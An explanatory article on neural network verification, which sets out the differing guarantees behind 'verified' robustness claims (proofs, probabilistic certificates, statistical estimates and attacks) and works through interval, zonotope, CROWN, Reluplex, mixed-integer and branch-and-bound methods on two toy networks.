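# Grades of guarantee in neural network verification: proofs, probabilistic certificates, estimates and attacks

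## What a verification claim says and what can stand behind it

Neural network verification aims to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some stated set. It borrows its methods from program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials was correct. Nobody can prove an image classifier correct in this way, because there is no mathematical definition of "cat" to check it against. Researchers therefore check narrower properties. They have mostly studied robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer. Networks often fail at this. Light vandalism on a stop sign can make a vehicle's vision network miss the sign.

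Researchers call a network "robust", "certified" or "verified" based on different kinds of evidence. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, a proof with a stated chance of error, an estimate from samples, or an attack that found no counterexample. Telling these apart requires an exact statement of the claim they all support.

### The local robustness property

For verification, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (for a gray-scale picture, one brightness value per pixel) and computes another list by passing the values through layers of simple operations. Most of these operations multiply and add. The rest are nonlinear, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A classifier outputs one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score.

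A local robustness property is defined by a test input x₀, its correct label y, a radius ε that limits how far the input may move, and a norm that measures that distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes in all coordinates. For an input with two coordinates, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates the permitted region as a square under ℓ∞, a disc under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1.

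Write f_i(x) for the score of class i. The margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

h(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), over all i ≠ y

The property is then that h(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, so a tie, h(x) = 0, counts as a violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) treats a tie as satisfying the property.

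Albarghouthi's running example is a handwritten 7 of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the property requires the classifier to label as a 7 every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. The property is local, so a proof for this 7 implies nothing about the next 7 in the test set, or about the same 7 rotated by ten degrees. Researchers therefore repeat the check over hundreds or thousands of test inputs and report the share for which it succeeds.

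Robustness is one case of a more general property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines this property as a requirement that if the input lies in one set, the output must lie in another. A much-studied example concerns a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions by choosing the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is slow and more than 55,947 feet away while one's own is fast, the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500. The grades of evidence below apply to such properties as well as to robustness on pictures of digits.

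The property holds exactly when the minimum of h over the region is above 0. Li and colleagues set up verification as this minimization problem. Running the network on any one input in the region gives an upper bound on the minimum, but a proof requires a lower bound.

### Two example networks

From here on, we use two networks as test cases, both small enough to work out by hand. Each has one input x, and we set the test input x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so the region is [−1, 1]. All the norms agree because there is only one coordinate.

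**Network A** has the margin h(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x. One can think of 0.5 + ReLU(x) as the score of the correct class and x as the score of the only other class. For x of 0 or more, ReLU(x) equals x, so the margin is 0.5. For negative x, the margin is 0.5 − x, which is larger. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds.

**Network B** has the margin h(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.98). The margin is 1 up to x = 0.98, then falls to 0 at x = 0.99 and −1 at x = 1. The property fails because the margin is negative on a stretch of length 0.01, which is 0.5% of the region's total length of 2.

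At the test input, network B has a margin of 1 and network A has a margin of 0.5. On 99% of the region, B's margin stays above A's minimum. Someone who judged the two networks by a few typical inputs could easily trust the wrong one.

### Refuting and proving

A single run of network B at x = 1 shows that it violates the property, because the margin there is −1. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the result holds whether the input came from a clever algorithm or a lucky guess.

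The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. For most of its problems, nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) places the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. That tool must submit its counterexample, and the organizers run it through the network themselves. A tool that reports that the property holds has no equally simple evidence to submit. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs that others could check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

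One harmful input refutes a claim about a whole interval of inputs, but a finite list of harmless inputs cannot prove it on its own. If a network has a positive margin at every point on a finite list in [−1, 1], adding three ReLU units can make the margin dip below 0 between two neighbouring points and return to its original values before the second. The altered network gives the same output as the original at every listed point. Checking those points, however many there are, therefore cannot distinguish a network whose margin is positive throughout the interval from one whose margin is not.

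Knowing how the network behaves between the tested points can close the gaps. The margin of network A never changes faster than x does. It is at least 0.5 at each of the five points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and every input in the region is within 0.25 of one of them, so the margin is at least 0.25 everywhere. This is a valid proof, and it needed only five runs. But the limit on the slope is a claim about all inputs, so tests alone cannot establish it, and somebody has to derive it from the network's formula.

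Computers handle only finitely many numbers, so a network has finitely many possible inputs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, treats the 8-bit images of a given size as a finite set. If a network has one 32-bit input, a computer can try every value between −1 and 1, since there are only about two billion. It cannot try every permitted version of the handwritten 7, because at 8 bits each of the 784 pixels has at least 26 permitted values within 0.1 of the original, which makes more than 10^1,100 pictures.

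*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes the same argument about the safety of programs in general. Logicians use Π₁ for statements of the form "for all cases, such and such", where each case can be checked mechanically. A proof can assure a statement of this kind, but testing cannot. The paper adds that "this verifier is sound" is also a "for all" claim about a program. Anyone who accepts the verifier's proof also accepts that claim.

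### Verdicts and grades

A verifier receives a network, a property and usually a time limit, and returns one of three verdicts. *Holds* means it reports that the property is true throughout the region. *Violated* means it has found a counterexample. *Unknown* covers everything else, including running out of time. The competition's files use "unsat" for holds and "sat" for violated, which newcomers tend to read backwards. Each file describes a counterexample, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no input fits the description.

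"Unknown" is an ordinary outcome even for the best tools. The proposer of one 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the competition, on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994. An "unknown" is not evidence against the network, and the scoring reflects this: a tool gets 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", 0 for an "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer.

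A positive result can carry any of the following grades.

| Grade | What produces it | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A proof method that may give up on some true properties | No input in the region violates the property. |
| Sound and complete | A proof method that confirms every true property, given enough time | No input in the region violates the property. |
| Probabilistically sound, at level α | A proof that relies on the verifier's own random samples | If the property were false, this answer would have had a chance of at most α. |
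| Statistical estimate | A number computed from samples, with no valid bound on its error | The estimate came out favourable, and nobody has limited how wrong it may be. |
| Attack-based (empirical robustness) | A search for counterexamples | The attacks tried found no counterexample. |

The top two rows end in the same sentence because completeness adds nothing to a "holds" result. It matters when a verifier fails to confirm a property: if the verifier is complete and had enough time, it would have confirmed a true property, so a counterexample must exist.

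In Li and colleagues' definition, the α in the middle row limits how often the verifier's random draws lead it to certify a non-robust input as robust, for example at most once in a thousand runs. It does not measure the share of the region that is harmful or the probability that this particular network is unsafe, which would also depend on how common unsafe networks were to begin with.

Common labels don't distinguish these guarantees. In the 2026 competition, "unsat" from α,β-CROWN rests on a search that can, in principle, be complete. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, returns "unsat" from a sound method and gives no verdict when its bounds are too loose. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, include a mode with only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox samples the region, searches for the worst outputs and returns "unsat" if none that it finds violates the property. Its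 developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", and the results list 204 of them in the same column as other tools' proofs. "Certificate" is also imprecise. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) applies it both to the deterministic result of a verifier and to the probabilistic result of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

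### Property, object and inference

The grade describes how someone reached a conclusion. A claim also depends on exactly what the conclusion is and what it is about, and authors often leave one or both unstated.

A probability can be part of the property being verified, which is different from the probability that the verifier has made a mistake. For example, "at least 99% of the inputs in the region get the right answer" is true of network B, and a sound verifier could prove it without any chance of error, although the robustness property is false. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies soundness and completeness to verifiers of such probabilistic properties too, and treats methods that are only "probably sound" as a separate class. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that probabilistic guarantees may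 miss rare events, such as the failures in the last 0.5% of network B's region.

Definitions of robustness also differ in which label the network must give throughout the region. Zhou and colleagues require the correct class, while Albarghouthi, as well as Szász and colleagues, require only the class that the network gave to the original input. A network that reads the 7 as a 1 throughout the region meets the second definition but not the first, so a share of "robust" inputs can mean two things.

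A guarantee may apply to a different object from the one that runs. The formulas for networks A and B use exact real numbers, while a running network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number function but unsound for the deployed program. In randomized smoothing, the difference is explicit. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that the base classifier f predicts most often under noise, but it doesn't cover f when run directly.

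**What kind of inference?** The table's grades column shows this, and standards bodies make some of the same distinctions. Under the 2023 ISO/IEC standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), states that sampling-based estimates of the chance of a violation "are not sound", though sampling can explore the input space widely and find counterexamples.

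*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, instead ranks verifiers on a single scale. Ad hoc testing is Level 1. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is zero. A proof that network A never fails would therefore be at the same level as a proof that network B fails with probability at most 0.5% on an input drawn at random from its region. The inference is equally strong in both cases, but an attacker who can choose the input can make network B fail every time.

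## Soundness: when "holds" can be trusted

A verifier is sound if every property for which it returns "holds" is true. The definition does not restrict other verdicts or require the verifier to ever return "holds", so a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. A program that always prints "violated" is also sound, even though it provides no counterexamples.

Only false "holds" verdicts therefore break soundness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* compares seven software verifiers on 912 properties of neural network code. One of them, CBMC, wrongly reported a violation 121 times but never wrongly reported that a property held. Another, PeSCo, made only ten mistakes, but all were false "holds" verdicts, out of the 34 it gave. One such mistake is enough to prove a tool unsound, though CBMC's lack of them on this benchmark doesn't prove it sound.

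### Over-approximation

The exact set of outputs a network can produce over an input region is usually too complicated to compute. A verifier can instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. As *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains, if every point in the larger set satisfies the property, so does every real output. The extra points can only lower the smallest margin in the set, so they may prevent the verifier from confirming a true property but cannot make it confirm a false one.

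The simplest over-approximation is a box, which gives each number in the network an interval. Interval arithmetic starts from the range of each input and works out the lowest and highest result of every operation in turn. For network A, with h(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x and x in [−1, 1], the steps are:

1. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
2. −x lies in [−1, 1].
3. Adding both ranges to 0.5 puts the margin in [−0.5, 2.5].

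The lower bound is not above 0, so the verdict is "unknown", even though the true range of the margin is [0.5, 1.5]. The margin could reach −0.5 only if ReLU(x) were 0 when x is 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it computes the two ranges separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same x.

A linear relaxation keeps that record by replacing ReLU(x) with a straight line that ReLU never falls below. Since ReLU(x) ≥ x for every x, the margin is at least 0.5 + x − x = 0.5. This bound equals the true minimum, and the verifier returns "holds".

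For network B, with h(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.98), interval arithmetic puts x − 0.98 in [−1.98, 0.02], its ReLU in [0, 0.02] and the margin in [−1, 1]. The lower bound is −1, so the verdict is again "unknown". This time the bounds are exact, because x appears only once in the formula, and the margin is −1 at x = 1. But the bounds alone don't show that they are exact, so the method returns "unknown" for this false property, as it did for the true one.

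Network B also shows why the larger set must leave nothing out. ReLU(x − 0.98) is 0 on 99% of the region. A verifier that treated it as 0 everywhere would calculate a margin of 1 and return a false "holds". The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. As Zhou and colleagues point out, bugs can make a verifier unsound even when its design is sound, and rounding errors can do the same.

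### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Researchers call interval arithmetic on networks interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r, which holds half the width of each interval. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b turns these into

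μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. For a ReLU layer, the method applies ReLU to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

If a verifier bounds each class's score separately, it must compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of a rival, even if no single input produces both. Gowal and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the last linear layer with the subtraction of the scores before they compute bounds, so that shared terms can cancel. For example, because ReLU(x) − x = ReLU(−x), the margin of network A can also be written as 0.5 + ReLU(−x). Interval arithmetic bounds this version within [0.5, 1.5], which proves the property, so the earlier "unknown" came from how we wrote the formula.

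Zonotopes retain more information than boxes. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a zonotope as the shape made by stretching, rotating and shifting a cube. The verifier writes each number in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related method called affine arithmetic, and gives the example of adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [−5, 9]. With affine arithmetic, x and y cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3].

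This method is exact for linear layers. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the verifier approximates the ReLU with a line and adds a new variable for the error. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) stays within 0.25 of the line 0.25 + 0.5x. With this approximation, the margin of network A becomes 0.75 − 0.5x + 0.25s, where s is the new variable. Its minimum is 0, which narrowly fails the requirement that h be above 0.

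*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that bounds each ReLU with one line below it and one above. CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it substitutes the lower line wherever a ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line wherever the coefficient is negative, repeating this layer by layer until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over the region has a simple formula, which for an ℓ∞ region is the function's value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

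In network B, the ReLU has a coefficient of −100, so CROWN needs the upper line. The ReLU's input, y = x − 0.98, lies in [−1.98, 0.02], so that line gives ReLU(y) ≤ 0.01(y + 1.98). Therefore h(x) ≥ −x, and the lower bound is −1.

The choice of the lower line can determine whether the property is proved. Any line ax with a between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(x), and for network A it gives a lower bound of a − 0.5, which proves the property if a is above 0.5. At a = 0, the bound is no better than the interval bound. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, requires the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, which is 0.5 here, so its bound is 0. CROWN can choose the slopes separately for each neuron, and Zhang and colleagues used it to certify radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

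A later version, α-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them to raise the bound. (Here α refers to the slopes, not an error probability.) Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition winner uses α-CROWN. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so bad tuning can prevent the verifier from returning "holds" but cannot make it return a false "holds".

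| Method | Lower bound for A | Verdict for A | Lower bound for B | Verdict for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, on the original formulas | −0.5 | unknown | −1 | unknown |
| Zonotopes | 0 | unknown | −1 | unknown |
| Linear bounds, with ReLU(x) ≥ x | 0.5 | holds | −1 | unknown |

Better bounds are enough to decide whether the property holds for network A, but no sound method can give network B a lower bound above −1, because network B's margin reaches −1.

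Tighter bounds usually take more computation. Li and colleagues rank intervals as the loosest of these methods, followed by zonotopes and then CROWN-type linear bounds, provided that the last two start from the same bounds on the intermediate layers. For a network with l layers of width w, the computation grows as lw² for intervals and as lw³ for the other two. This is still feasible for many networks. Zhang and colleagues certified a radius for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly, another widely used method, also encloses each ReLU between linear bounds.

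### How looseness grows with depth

A box around one layer's outputs usually contains points that no input reaches. The next layer transforms those points along with the reachable ones, and the verifier draws a new box around all the results. Krukowski and colleagues call the resulting growth the wrapping effect.

Suppose each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and the inputs fill the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The first rotation moves the square's corners onto the axes, about 1.41 from the origin, so the new box has that half-width. The second layer rotates the whole box, which brings the half-width to 2. After eight layers, the rotations add up to a full turn and every input is back where it started. The true range is again [−1, 1] in each coordinate, but the interval bounds are [−16, 16].

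The problem is worse in higher dimensions. Krukowski and colleagues show that a random rotation of n coordinates multiplies the width of the interval box by about 0.8√n. With 100 coordinates, the box grows about 8 times wider per layer. After ten layers it is roughly a billion times as wide as the original, while the smallest box around the true outputs is only about 8 times as wide. Zonotopes avoid this growth in linear layers, although ReLUs still add some looseness.

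In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) show why interval propagation loses precision. In a purely linear network, exact bounds come from multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values. Interval propagation takes each layer's absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. Before training, the ratio of the exact width to the interval width shrinks polynomially as the layers get wider and exponentially as the network gets deeper. But two layers can be enough to prevent a proof. In one of their small ReLU networks, the true minimum margin is 0.3, but the interval bound is −0.6.

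Training can make a network easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues included interval bounds in the quantity that training minimizes, which made the bounds much tighter. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their method left 8.05% of test images without a proof at ε = 0.3, compared with 19.32% for the best previous method. Mao and colleagues found that this kind of training makes interval bounds nearly exact but lowers ordinary accuracy. Training methods that don't use intervals barely tighten the bounds, so interval bounds can be expected to return "unknown" for a deep network trained in the usual way, whether or not the network is robust.

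### What "unknown" means

A verifier may return "unknown" because the property is false, because its bounds are too loose, because it ran out of time or memory, or because it doesn't support an operation. In the comparison of software verifiers, 5,414 of the 6,384 runs (85%) ended without a verdict. One tool, 2LS, returned "unknown" for 894 of the 912 properties. About half of the properties were true, so one that 2LS marked "unknown" was still about as likely to be true as false.

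A verifier's "unknown" is some evidence of a violation if the tool is known to have confirmed nearly every true property of similar networks, but the verdict alone is not. The size of the lower bound is also a poor guide to whether the property is violated, since the bound for a deep network can be hugely negative even when the true minimum is above 0.

Some authors don't report "unknown" separately. Li and colleagues' definition has only two outputs, and "not verified" covers both false properties and true ones the verifier couldn't prove. In Liu and colleagues' survey, a method may return "violated" just because its over-approximation extends beyond the permitted outputs. Interval arithmetic would then report that network A violates a property it satisfies. A reader who sees "violated" should check whether the tool supplied a counterexample. A verifier that finds neither a proof nor a counterexample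 can split the region and bound each part separately, which is the idea behind branch and bound.

### Conflicting uses of "sound"

Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never answers "holds" for a false property, and complete if it answers "holds" for every true one. Suppose an attack tries the inputs −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on network B, finds a margin of 1 each time and answers "holds". The attack is unsound, because network B's property is false. It is still complete, because a true property has no counterexamples to find, so the attack will always answer "holds" for one. Completeness is of little use without soundness, since a program that always prints "holds" is also complete.

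Szász and colleagues note that others use different terminology. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) divides algorithms into three classes. "Unsound" algorithms can only disprove some false properties, "incomplete" ones can only prove some true properties, and "complete" ones settle every property correctly. An attack is unsound in this scheme, even if it answers "unknown" when it finds no counterexample. Under the definition based on "holds" verdicts, an attack that answers this way is sound because it never returns "holds".

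Definitions also differ on the "violated" verdict. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* requires a sound verifier to produce genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs, so CBMC would be unsound because of its 121 false alarms. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verifying and synthesizing systems, calls a verifier complete if it answers "no" whenever the property fails. A program that always answers "no" is both sound and complete under that paper's definitions.

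The confusion over "soundness" is older in bug-finding. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, use the word for the ability to detect every possible error of a certain class, and consider tools that depend on test cases unsound almost by definition. At the same workshop, Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, argued for finding "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can actually occur, which are exactly what testing finds. Smaragdakis (2016) observed that people still usually call a tool that runs the program sound if it warns only of real bugs, but call a tool that analyses the code without running it sound if it catches every bug.

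Both uses follow from the rule in Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* that an analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth. A verifier claims that there are no errors, while a bug finder claims that an error exists. A sound verifier is also a complete bug finder, because it never gives a faulty program a clean result. The meaning of "false positive" also depends on which claim is being made. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, equates soundness with having no false positives, since a positive there is a certified property. For a bug finder, a positive is a warning, so the same guarantee means having no false negatives.

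From here on, "sound" refers only to "holds" verdicts, and a verifier is "complete" if it returns "holds" for every true property, given enough time. A "violated" verdict still needs a counterexample. An attack that finds none should return "unknown", because returning "holds" would make it unsound.

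## Completeness: when a verifier must reach an answer

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it returns "holds" for every true property. Soundness doesn't guarantee this, since a sound verifier may never prove anything. This definition puts no condition on false properties, so a complete verifier may run forever on every false one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which the verifier must eventually produce either a proof or a counterexample. The complete methods for ReLU networks described below meet both definitions.

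### Four combinations

Completeness and soundness are independent. The table shows four programs run on network A, which satisfies its property, and network B, which does not.

| Sound? | Complete? | Program | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Split at every ReLU and solve each case exactly | holds | violated |
| yes | no | Interval arithmetic on the original formulas | unknown | unknown |
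| no | yes | Always print "holds" | holds | holds |
| no | no | Print "holds" if the margin at x₀ is above 0.75, otherwise "unknown" | unknown | holds |

The last program gets both networks wrong, because the margin at the test input is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. SobolBox, the sampling tool from the 2026 competition, has the same two defects. It can return a false "holds", and Ladner and colleagues note that it returns "unknown" for any network whose effective input dimension exceeds 21,201.

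### Splitting at the ReLUs

A ReLU is active if its input is 0 or more and inactive if its input is negative. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the margin is a linear function of the network's input, and the inputs that produce those states are defined by linear inequalities. Linear programming can therefore find the exact minimum margin for that combination of states. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations, so a verifier can solve them all and take the smallest result as the exact minimum margin.

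Network A has one ReLU, which changes state at x = 0:

- For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) = x and the margin is 0.5 + x − x = 0.5.
- For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) = 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, with a minimum of 0.5 at x = 0.

Both minima are above 0, so the verdict is "holds". Network B's ReLU changes state at x = 0.98:

- For x in [−1, 0.98], the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 1.
- For x in [0.98, 1], the margin is 1 − 100(x − 0.98) = 99 − 100x, with a minimum of −1 at x = 1.

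The second case contains a counterexample, x = 1. The bounds in the previous section also reached −1 but could not establish that any input attained it. The calculation here is exact, so a real input attains the minimum, and running the network on that input confirms it.

With 300 ReLUs there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. But many ReLUs are stable, meaning they keep the same state throughout a small region and need no split. In a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues could not rule out a change of state for about 312 of them on average. The number of unstable ReLUs affects verification time more than the size of the network does. Two of their classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

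### Constraint solving: Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats verification as constraint solving. It searches for values that satisfy the network's equations, the limits on the input and the negation of the property (h(x) ≤ 0 for robustness). It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment and repeatedly adjusts variables that are outside their limits. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

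On network B, the search could start at x = 0, where the ReLU's input is −0.98, its output is 0 and the margin is 1. To bring the margin down to 0, Reluplex raises the output to 0.01. The output no longer matches the input, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.01 too, which moves x to 0.99. All the constraints now hold, and a margin of 0 counts as a violation, so Reluplex has found a counterexample at x = 0.99 without splitting anything.

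On network A, these repairs repeat without making progress. Raising x lowers the margin, but updating the ReLU's output to match returns the margin to 0.5. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU after a set number of repairs (five in the experiments) and treats its active and inactive states as separate problems. For network A, neither problem has a solution, so the property holds.

Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete and that, with a suitable strategy, it always finishes. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers. They tested it on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. For the property that limits the "do nothing" score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, Reluplex returned "holds" for 41 networks after about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours, and ran out of time on the other four.

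### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues instead write the whole network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, known to lie between l and u, and output y. If l is negative and u positive, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0.

If a = 1, the first two inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the last two force y = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and a general-purpose solver can minimize the margin.

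This encoding is closely related to the linear bounds of the previous section. In network B, l = −1.98 and u = 0.02. If a may be any number between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow y to be as high as 0.01(z + 1.98), which is the same upper line that CROWN uses. Solvers begin with this easier problem and then fix a at 0 or 1 where necessary. Tighter values of l and u make the easier problem more accurate, and if they show that the ReLU is stable, a is unnecessary. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and compute tighter ones only for ReLUs that the interval bounds don't show to be stable.

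### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is designed to settle many cases at once. The verifier computes a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is above 0, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier splits one unstable ReLU, computes a bound for each half, and continues only with halves whose bound is still 0 or below. If it finds an input with a margin of 0 or less, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

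The bounding method has to take the splits into account. Suppose a verifier splits network A and considers the inactive case, where x ≤ 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x. If the bounding method ignores the constraint x ≤ 0, it minimizes the margin over all of [−1, 1] and gets −0.5 at x = 1. No ReLUs are left to split, so the verifier can never prove the property. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that ordinary CROWN with branch and bound is incomplete for this kind of reason, unless a slower linear-programming solver checks the remaining cases.

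Their method, β-CROWN, adds a term for each split. In the inactive case of network A, x ≤ 0, so adding βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the margin, and the minimum of 0.5 − x + βx over [−1, 1] is a valid lower bound. With β = 0 it is −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the case. As with the slopes in α-CROWN, a bad choice of β can weaken the bound but cannot make it invalid. If no input can produce a combination of states, such as x < 0 together with x ≥ 0.98, β-CROWN can raise the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard that combination. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

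α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines this method with tuned slopes and with extra constraints that tighten the bounds. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. The runner-up, vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, mixes similar ingredients.

### The cost of completeness

All of these methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one whenever one exists could be used to solve, in polynomial time, every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

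Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can compute a clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The sum of n clauses reaches n only if all of them are satisfied. A verifier that can tell whether the output reaches n has therefore solved the logic problem. Since a network's inputs may also lie between 0 and 1, the construction includes further ReLUs to keep them close to one end or the other.

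Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written down with a manageable number of digits, and their method of keeping inputs near 0 or 1 was also flawed. The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, which fits the experience that running time depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs.

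*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that a property holds, is coNP-hard, again for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true properties have no short proof. This helps explain why a "holds" verdict is harder to check than a counterexample.

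Computational hardness also limits incomplete methods. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee for every network a certified radius within a constant factor of the true one.

NP-completeness does not prove that verification needs exponential time. Papers that give such lower bounds have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Two papers refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explicitly assumes it in a proof about networks with ℓ layers and d inputs. The proof rules out algorithms that run in time N^p, where N is the length of the problem's description, if p grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². This bound may still be true, but it needs another proof.

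Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose a weaker assumption for such proofs. It rules out 3-SAT algorithms that run in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ above 0, and the new algorithms are slower than that. The new algorithms also don't help today's verifiers. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Verification remains NP-complete, because that result never depended on ETH.

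### "Our verifier is complete", with a time limit

Completeness describes what a verifier does with unlimited time, but every published experiment has a time limit. Under such a limit, complete verifiers can "behave like incomplete verifiers", as Tjeng and colleagues put it. If a complete verifier stops without a proof or a counterexample, its verdict is "unknown". Reluplex was complete, but it ran out of time on four collision-avoidance networks and so did not determine whether the property held for them.

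If an author counts timeouts as "not verified", that label does not imply that a counterexample exists, even when the method is complete. A reader needs separate figures for proofs, counterexamples and timeouts, along with the time limit and hardware.

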